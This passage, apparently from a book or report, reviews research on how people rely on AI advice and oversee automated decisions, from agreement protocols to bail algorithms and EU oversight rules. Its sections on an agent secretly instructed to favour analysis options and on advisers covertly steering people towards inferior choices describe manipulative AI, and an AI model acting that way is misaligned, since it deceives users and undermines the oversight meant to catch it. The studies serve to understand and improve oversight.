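In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi varied the money at stake and the competence of the adviser. Higher stakes tended to make people take longer without noticeably improving their accuracy. A more competent adviser improved their use of advice more than higher stakes did.

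*Raising the Stakes* (2025) also found that people deliberated for longer when more was at stake. Their RAIR and RSR did not improve significantly, and RSR tended to be lower, which would mean more overreliance. Overall, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice, so they may simply have followed the AI less. Under high stakes, this pattern seemed to shift towards following the AI even when it was wrong, perhaps because people afraid of making a mistake feel safer deferring.

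In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by contrast, financial incentives made people more accurate when AI advice was available but not without it, so the incentives probably changed how people used the advice rather than how well they could answer. Asking for advice less often, as these participants did, improves accuracy only if the advice they avoid is worse than their own judgement.

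Most of these incentives reward right answers, whereas a doctor or a loan officer may worry more about the penalty for a wrong one. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial that varies this penalty, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with help from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Each right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents. Copying the AI earns an average of about 12.5 cents per picture with the lowest penalty and 4 cents with the highest, so it earns more than skipping the picture at every penalty. But people who can count correctly more than two-thirds of the time would earn more by ignoring the AI, whatever the penalty, unless copying it saves enough time to attempt more pictures. The registration, last updated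 in September 2026, contains no results.

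## If a person and an AI talk until they agree, is the agreement right?

A doctor can feel that a patient's abdomen is tender, which an AI system may have no way to record. The AI may have learned from far more patients than she will ever treat. If they exchange estimates and revise them in turn, they might settle on a better answer than either had at the start. Theorists have worked out conditions that guarantee this, but in recent experiments people often agreed with an AI for other reasons.

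### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree, even if they then see different evidence. If each knows the other's estimate of how likely something is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, even if they never describe their evidence to each other.

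This is possible because each estimate carries information about the evidence behind it. If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 70% and her colleague puts it at 40%, she can infer that he has seen evidence against pneumonia, and lower her estimate. If she lowers it only to 65%, he can infer that her evidence is strong.

The theorem's assumptions don't fit a doctor and an AI. Both would need to start with the same correct *prior*, meaning their beliefs before seeing any evidence. They would also have to update their beliefs by the exact rules of probability, which can take more computation than is feasible. The Danish family doctors failed at a much simpler version of this task when they counted a dipstick result twice.

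Even when the assumptions hold, the person and the AI may agree without pooling what they know. Suppose a doctor and an AI each see a different one of two coin tosses and have to estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would have known whether the coins matched.

### A protocol with weaker assumptions

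Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced perfect rationality with a form of calibration. In the simplest version of their protocol, the doctor and the AI estimate the chance of a yes/no outcome for one patient after another:

1. The AI gives a probability based on its data about the patient.
2. The doctor sees that figure and gives her own, based on what she knows about the patient.
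3. The AI gives a new figure, which can take hers into account, and they continue to alternate.
4. They stop when two successive figures are within a chosen distance, called ε, of each other.
5. They learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient.

*Conversation calibration* requires the figures to be calibrated not only overall but also among the cases in which the other party has just given a particular figure. In each round, for every current figure v and every previous figure v′ from the other party:

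average outcome, given v and v′ = v

For example, when the AI estimates a 40% chance of illness and the doctor replies with 60%, six in ten of those patients must turn out to be ill. This requires much less than perfect rationality, because each estimate has to be right only given the other party's last message, not the whole conversation.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately meet this condition, whoever it talks to. They only assume that the doctor is calibrated. The condition is easier to meet than Aumann's, but nothing in the protocol makes her meet it.

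### Why each disagreement reduces the error

Take 100 patients for whom the AI said 40% and the doctor replied 60%. If she is conversation-calibrated, 60 of them are ill. The *squared error* of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. The average for each figure is:

AI's 40%: 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28

doctor's 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

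The error fell by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two figures. This is always so when the new figure is calibrated given the old one:

fall in average squared error = (v − v′)²

If the conversation continues, the gap must be at least ε, so the squared error on that case falls by at least ε² on average. If the two still disagree on more than a fraction δ of all cases, the average error over all cases falls by more than ε²δ in that round. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so they can disagree on that many cases for at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

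With ε and δ both set at 0.1, each round removes at least 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001. The doctor and the AI will therefore come within 10 percentage points of each other on at least 90% of cases, but the theorem's limit is 1,000 rounds. At five seconds a message, 1,000 rounds would take 83 minutes for one patient. The paper's limit is three times as high for a single conversation between two perfectly rational parties who share a prior.

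These limits describe the worst case, in which every disagreement is only just large enough to count. For a yes/no question, a calibrated first figure already has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which lowers the limit to about 250 rounds. If the person and the AI differ by 20 points on half of all cases, one round reduces that error by 0.02, so they could continue at that rate for only about a dozen rounds.

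Doctors don't usually talk in probabilities, so Collina and colleagues also analyse a version in which each side names the action it would take, such as ordering a scan. The two sides agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 with the same settings, although ε now measures a loss of benefit instead of a gap between probabilities. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, but the limit for exchanging probabilities grows with that number and reaches 5,000 rounds for five possible diagnoses.

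### What the guarantee leaves out

A doctor who counts a piece of evidence twice can make the estimate worse. Suppose the AI correctly estimates 66% and she replies 79%, as in the earlier example of the two urine tests. Her reply adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the average squared error. A calibrated AI would go back to 66% on its next turn, but if she kept insisting on 79%, they would never agree.

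Copying the AI, however, satisfies the condition, because if the AI's first figures are calibrated and the doctor repeats them, hers are calibrated too. The two then agree after one message each, and the conversation has improved nothing. The theorem guarantees that the final figure will be at least as accurate as the doctor's first one, but she gives that first figure after seeing the AI's. A doctor who would have been more accurate alone can therefore reach a worse answer by agreeing, even when the theorem's conditions are met. In this theory, only long disagreements guarantee large improvements, so quick agreement is weak evidence that the doctor and the AI did better together than either would have done alone.

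Calibration also depends on learning the outcomes of enough cases to cover each combination of figures. Collina and colleagues also assume that both sides act in good faith.

Later work has extended the mathematics. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses a stronger condition than conversation calibration, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption of a common prior for groups of people and AI agents. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) applies conversation calibration to agents that exchange either proposed actions or probabilities for a fixed number of rounds. No published experiment seems to have tested the protocol with people, so nobody knows how close a doctor would come to being conversation-calibrated.

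### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

When people talk to an AI at work, they usually exchange arguments instead of probabilities, and often no outcome settles who was right. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such conversations in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Fifty professionals trained in estimating cause and effect from data worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

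The analysts' client was an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, and otherwise close it, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices, each of which could change the estimated effect by several percentage points.

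For each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option an analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the choice and make the best honest case for that option. It was told not to invent data or hide results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports how often analysts followed the agent on each.

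| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for differences between farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

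Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched a coin flip 50% of the time. The registered measure was the *flip rate*:

flip rate = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 60 to 83. Because the agent's side was set by a coin toss, differences between analysts can't explain an effect of this size.

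Many analysts had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent argued for its option before the analyst had taken a side. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a competent colleague's suggestion is reasonable when both options are defensible and you have no preference.

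But analysts who did have a preference often gave it up. In the 38 cases where they stated a preference before the agent did, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it. Judging first protected Yan's trainee teachers much better, but the advice they received contained mistakes they could find, whereas the analysts heard good arguments for a defensible option.

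### The final recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour either extending or closing the service. When it favoured extending, 54% of analysts recommended extending, compared with 36% when it favoured closing. The estimated effect, 17 points after rounding, was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Analysts may also have been more willing to recommend an option their own estimate contradicted when the agent favoured it, but that 23-point effect could also be due to chance.

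By this stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold from the board, so there was less left to argue about. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an analysis that wasn't preregistered, the sides the agent took on the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the final step would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

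### Whose reasons were they?

Afterwards, without access to the conversation, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 versus 73 out of 100).

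The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so Chinese and German press accounts go beyond the evidence when they describe this as experts failing to notice the AI's influence. The analysts were asked for reasons, and a good argument for yield per hectare is just as good if an AI suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, someone who later reads the report sees an explanation that looks like an independent judgement, with no sign that a coin flip could have produced the opposite one.

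### Better code, same influence

Another eleven analysts chose not to use the agent. Reviewers who didn't know who had used it found serious errors of method or code in six of their eleven analyses, compared with three of the fifty done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The analysts weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in skill, but the gap is large enough that banning the agent would be a risky remedy.

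The trial therefore contained two kinds of decision: whether the code was valid, which had a right answer, and which measure to use, which did not. The agent probably helped with the first, and its arguments largely determined the second. Expertise may protect people only from mistakes they can recognise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and check the agent's work. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With only fifty participants, the trial could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

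The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. They did one task with artificial data. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial also didn't include a human colleague arguing from the same hidden instructions, so it can't show whether an AI has more influence than a person would.

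No coin flip decides what an ordinary agent favours, but it isn't neutral either. Without instructions to favour anything, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten teams analysed the same programme with its help, they could all reach the same conclusion and seem to have confirmed it ten times. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this particularly in AI safety research, where the models under study may also help with the analysis.

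They suggest that an agent should point out each judgement call as it comes up, then either give the best case for both options or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Organisations could decide which choices need a person's own judgement and allow time for it. Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial didn't test any of these ideas. Asking for the analyst's view first looks the least promising on its own, given how many analysts switched once the agent disagreed.

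### Advisers with hidden aims

The agent in the Anthropic trial argued honestly for options that were all defensible. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested an AI that steered people towards worse options (*Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment.

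The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another was secretly told it would earn 100 points if the person ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best. A third had the same aim plus a set of known influence tactics.

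The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight. If 10% of people would otherwise prefer one, multiplying the odds by eight would raise that to 47%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. The influence tactics didn't reliably add to the effect.

| Participants who called the adviser helpful | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
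|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The ratings fell somewhat, and some participants said without prompting that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. But most people who talked to a misaligned adviser still found it helpful, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect one.

The problems were hypothetical and participants only stated preferences, so people spending their own money might be more careful. The advisers had participants' personality profiles, which an ordinary chatbot may lack. The "best" option in the emotional problems was partly the researchers' opinion, since people can reasonably differ about how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the financial options were much more clearly inferior, including a product that didn't exist.

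Collina and colleagues' assumption of good faith fails here. Their protocol would still offer some protection if the person learned the outcome every time, because she would see that following the adviser's figures led to bad results and could start discounting them. But someone who buys only one fitness tracker has no series of outcomes to learn from.

### Several AIs that agree

A person can check one AI by asking others. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies this in theory, with one person questioning several AIs in separate private conversations. Collina and colleagues also extend their protocol to groups. For a group of one person and two AIs, the limit at the earlier settings rises to 6,000 rounds.

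Tsuchiya and Baba compared panels of one, three and five AI advisers. People predicted income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers mostly agreed, people overrelied on them more. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance worse. A more human-like style made the advisers seem more useful in some tasks without increasing the pressure to conform.

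Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, as these were, and their errors are independent, they will all be right on 34.3% of cases and all wrong on 2.7%, so they will be right about 93% of the time when they agree. But if they always make the same mistakes, they will always agree and be right only 70% of the time. The advisers in this experiment were small models trained on the same 500 cases and chosen so that their predictions varied. Their errors probably fell between these extremes, and participants had no easy way to tell where.

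A conversation-calibrated person would have learned how often a unanimous panel was right and trusted it to that extent. The results cast doubt on the assumption that people do this, though some overreliance on a unanimous panel is unavoidable because a profile may contain nothing to show that all three are wrong. A hospital that wants a second AI opinion should therefore find out how often its two systems make the same mistake, since two products built on the same underlying model may agree largely because they share that model.

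### Reliance without a right answer

Like RAIR and RSR, conversation calibration requires a right answer, because there is no error to reduce without an outcome to compare an estimate with. The choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost had no right answer, so the cooperative's analysts could not overrely or underrely on the AI in the usual sense.

The flip rate still works in such cases because it measures influence, whether good or bad. But zero is not the right target, since an analyst who refused to listen would score zero. A high flip rate is a problem mainly when someone else believes the choice was independent, or when the agent's preference conflicts with what the client wants.

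Asking the client would settle some of these choices. Yield per hectare matters more if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per unit of cost matters more if it is short of money. An analyst who relies on the agent well would let it explain the difference and then ask the board. The choice between methods is more technical. Comparing changes over time assumes that enrolled and unenrolled farms would have followed similar trends without the service, and earlier years of data can show whether that is plausible.

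If a choice is still open after that, the analyst can check whether it affects the conclusion. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and an agent that can write one can run them all. If the service meets the board's threshold in all 16, the agent's preferences made no difference to the conclusion. If it meets the threshold in only eight, the report should state which choices the conclusion depends on, even if the analyst and the agent agree on all of them.

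## How well does human review with a power to override work?

The farming cooperative's analysts could overrule their AI agent at any time, but they usually accepted its choices. Many organisations rely on the same power to keep automated decisions under control. This is *human review*, the most common oversight design. In a benefits office, for example, software might propose rejecting a claim, and a caseworker would read the file and either sign the rejection or pay the claim.

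For her review to improve decisions, the caseworker needs:

- information that the software lacks, or some way to check how it used the information it had
- enough competence to recognise a wrong proposal
- enough time to read the file
- the authority to overrule the software
- a reason to disagree, because approving is usually less work and easier to defend

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops where experts oversaw an AI grading system, adds that good oversight depends on overseers being motivated and finding the work meaningful.

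Even then, like the X-ray readers Carla and Deniz, she beats the software only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and she catches 40 of those errors. If she also overrules 5% of the 900 right proposals, she adds 45 new errors, and the office ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. In general, review reduces errors only if:

share of right proposals overruled < share of wrong proposals corrected × e/(1 − e)

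As the software becomes more accurate, a reviewer can make fewer mistaken overrides without lowering overall accuracy. If she catches 40% of the software's errors, she can overrule up to 4.4% of its correct proposals when it is wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.8% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

### The EU's oversight rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to:

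- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

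A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately checked and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 9% of them. As with panels of AI advisers, the figure would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes.

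These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as marking exams and scoring credit applications. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act covers overseers' competence and authority more fully than their time, independent information or reason to disagree. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

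Some evidence supports the rule on awareness. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Of those warned about AI errors, 93% later reported noticing mistakes, compared with 82% of the others. The paper concludes that such warnings make people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But among people who noticed mistakes, the warned and unwarned groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

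### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without correcting them. For example, an agency that uses software to help decide benefits claims can point to the caseworker's oversight when critics attack the software, and can blame the caseworker when a decision goes wrong, although she didn't choose the software and can't repair it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that case to democratic review.

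Accuracy is arguably only one purpose of review. A named official can also explain a decision, hear an appeal, answer for the result and consider circumstances that no one thought to record. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, invited Greek teachers to comment on AI grading. About three-quarters of the comments that raised concerns were about moral blind spots rather than technical limits. One teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back, a question that a more accurate AI wouldn't settle.

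This reply works better for appeals than for routine approval. A claimant who appeals brings new information and a reason to disagree, and an office may get few enough appeals to give each one proper time. But people appeal only against decisions that hurt them, so a student will contest a mark that is too low but not one that is too high. Routine review is supposed to catch both kinds of error, and whether it does is an empirical question.

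### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyse 1,891 hearings at which a judge either set cash bail or released the arrested person without a deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scored each person's risk from their age and criminal record, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

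| Share of cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the algorithm's | 70% | 76% |
| Algorithm favoured cash bail, judge didn't set it | 21% | 17% |
| Algorithm opposed cash bail, judge set it | 9% | 7% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it more often, but it hardly changed how often they set cash bail.

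Accuracy is harder to measure, because no one knows whether a person who received cash bail would have committed a crime if released without it. Random assignment gets around this problem. Since both groups should contain the same mix of people, the researchers can compare their errors using only those whom the judge released without bail:

change in errors = change in number released who offend − change in number released who don't

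Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, showing judges the recommendation leads them to release five fewer people who go on to offend and eight more who don't. Those eight would otherwise have faced bail unnecessarily, so the judges make 13 fewer errors.

In the real data, the recommendation did not significantly affect either kind of error. In cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it correctly.

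The algorithm never decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. It would have set cash bail in 36% of cases, and it would have set bail unnecessarily significantly more often than the judges did. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a release that leads to a crime. For new crimes of any kind, the judges were clearly better if the unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad. For violent crimes, the figure is 0.35, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' longer 2024 version. Below these values, it is unclear from the data which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weighting that the researchers tried. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

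The researchers concluded that a court should show the recommendation only for people with high scores on all three risks, but doing so would prevent only about one error per hundred cases. All these results come from one county and from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

### When judges override a better algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants, they raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The comparison is with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, which the researchers could estimate because cases go to judges more or less at random. Ninety per cent of judges did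 worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they began detaining others who posed little risk. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

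The contrast with Wisconsin may come partly from how the researchers compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm couldn't score worse for being stricter. In Wisconsin, the algorithm's recommendations depended on a built-in cut-off, and they called for cash bail more often than the judges imposed it. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its cut-off is too low.

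Overconfidence may explain some of the bad overrides. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

Judges also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for following or overriding a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm attracts less blame if the defendant reoffends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon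 returned to their previous behaviour. Public scrutiny therefore changed how often judges agreed with the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on risk assessment in criminal courts. They conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them and show little sign of relying on them too much. Automation bias may be a smaller problem for judges than for the radiologists in earlier experiments, but judges don't correct an algorithm's errors by ignoring its good advice.

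### Bankers, customers and the same advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both the people who review an AI's advice and the people who receive it. At a German savings bank, 27 bankers each rated the default risk of ten personal loans and recommended whether to invest. They then saw an AI's risk rating and could revise their advice. The bank gave them the final say.

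The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Because each recommendation was either right or wrong, these figures imply that in every 100 recommendations, roughly 13 or 14 overrides corrected the AI and 16 or 17 introduced an error. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had little basis for a good override.

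In one experiment, 130 customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before and once after seeing advice. Some saw the AI's advice, and others saw advice from a banker working with the AI. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans, but customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. A third group saw the joint advice labelled as a banker's alone and followed it about as often as those who knew the AI was involved. In a later online experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust, not to a belief that the joint advice was more accurate.

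This resembles Green's worry, since a person's involvement made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. Here, though, customers benefited. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher with joint advice than with the AI's advice, although their method gives extra weight to loans that lost nearly everything, so the average gain in euros may be less impressive. They warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. A bank that advertises human review should therefore check whether its reviewers improve the advice, because customers apparently won't check this themselves.

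### Marking the same homework

Goulas and colleagues tested whether reviewers treat an AI's mistakes differently from a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and told them the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always three points off. In the harsh version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved a 2. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were correct.

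| Average distance from the fair mark after review | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from an AI. The researchers estimated this gap at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers, while the unadjusted gap in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, thinking that they came from an AI made no significant difference.

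Overriding improved the marks in all four groups but removed only 36% to 54% of the error, even though reviewers had a checklist that gave away the answer. The remaining error was much larger than the effect of the AI label, which suggests that many reviewers are reluctant to move far from an existing mark, whoever gave it. Teachers marking real homework have no such checklist, but they may take more care with their own students' work than survey volunteers whose reward was a 50-cent charity donation.

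Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent, which makes teachers more willing to leave its marks unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The effect of the label was clearest among younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to justify choosing reviewers by these traits.

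### Do overseers lose the skills they need?

Reviewers who stop doing the work themselves may gradually become worse at spotting mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

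Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, and the study compared different patients before and after the AI was introduced. Doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it beforehand. Since such software usually raises detection, the patients or the workload may also have changed. The doctors may still have become less attentive when the AI was switched off, but the study can't show how much of the fall in detection this explains.

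People who are still learning may be more at risk, as the 12-week chess trial suggested. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on finding faults in code. Overseers of AI agents need that skill most, because they have to find mistakes in code they didn't write. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than chat assistants, which do less of the work.

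Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that AI can also weaken overseers by replacing conversations with colleagues. On this view, a doctor's expertise depends partly on asking other doctors for advice and hearing them disagree, and an AI that sounds certain gives her less reason to ask. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and suggests that users of such models may become less tolerant of criticism. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes professionals worse at catching an AI's errors, but the possibility is a reason to evaluate more than how a single reviewer works with the AI.

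### What advice protocols would change

Judging first seems likely to help with the homework problem. A teacher who had to mark the work before seeing the 5 would probably have written down an 8, and would then have had a reason to question the 5. The German bankers also judged first, and they saw only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation. But they had no extra facts about the loans, and their overrides were still no better than chance.

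An explanation could list the facts the AI had already used, although a similar notice didn't stop the Danish family doctors from counting the dipstick result twice. A court could also ask judges to name a relevant fact that the algorithm lacked each time they override it. This would encourage judges to do what the best ones in Angelova's study already seem to do, though a weak judge could still comply by naming an out-of-state address.

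Training and feedback might improve overrides, since an organisation that records proposals, overrides and outcomes can find out whose overrides help. It could then teach other reviewers to look for the same things, or restrict the power to override. This would be harder for courts than for hospitals, because courts never learn what detained defendants would have done if released. Courts could use the Wisconsin method of hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases to test whether showing it improves decisions, although one judge may not see enough cases for a reliable answer.

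None of these protocols changes who gets blamed. If a caseworker has to justify each override in writing but can approve a rejection with one click, showing her the AI's confidence won't make it any safer for her to disagree. Her managers would have to protect her when she overrides in good faith, and treat a careless approval as seriously as a careless override. No protocol would solve the problem Green raises, of an algorithm that shouldn't be used to make the proposal at all.

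Advice protocols also make it harder for review to save time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports that a UK trial of AI marking found oversight more complicated than expected, and that it may not save academics time in the long run. Suppose our caseworker needs ten minutes to judge a claim herself and one minute to approve the software's proposal. Judging 1,000 claims before seeing the proposals would take her at least 167 hours, compared with 17 hours for approving them all. If the office has only 17 hours, the software is making most of the decisions, even if she approves each one.

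## Is it better to divide the cases than to decide them together?

A caseworker with 17 hours for 1,000 claims could let the software decide the claims on which it has high confidence and spend her time on the rest. Whether this would work better than having it advise her on every claim depends on how well people and AI decide together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

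### Combined results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g* to compare experiments with different scoring. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

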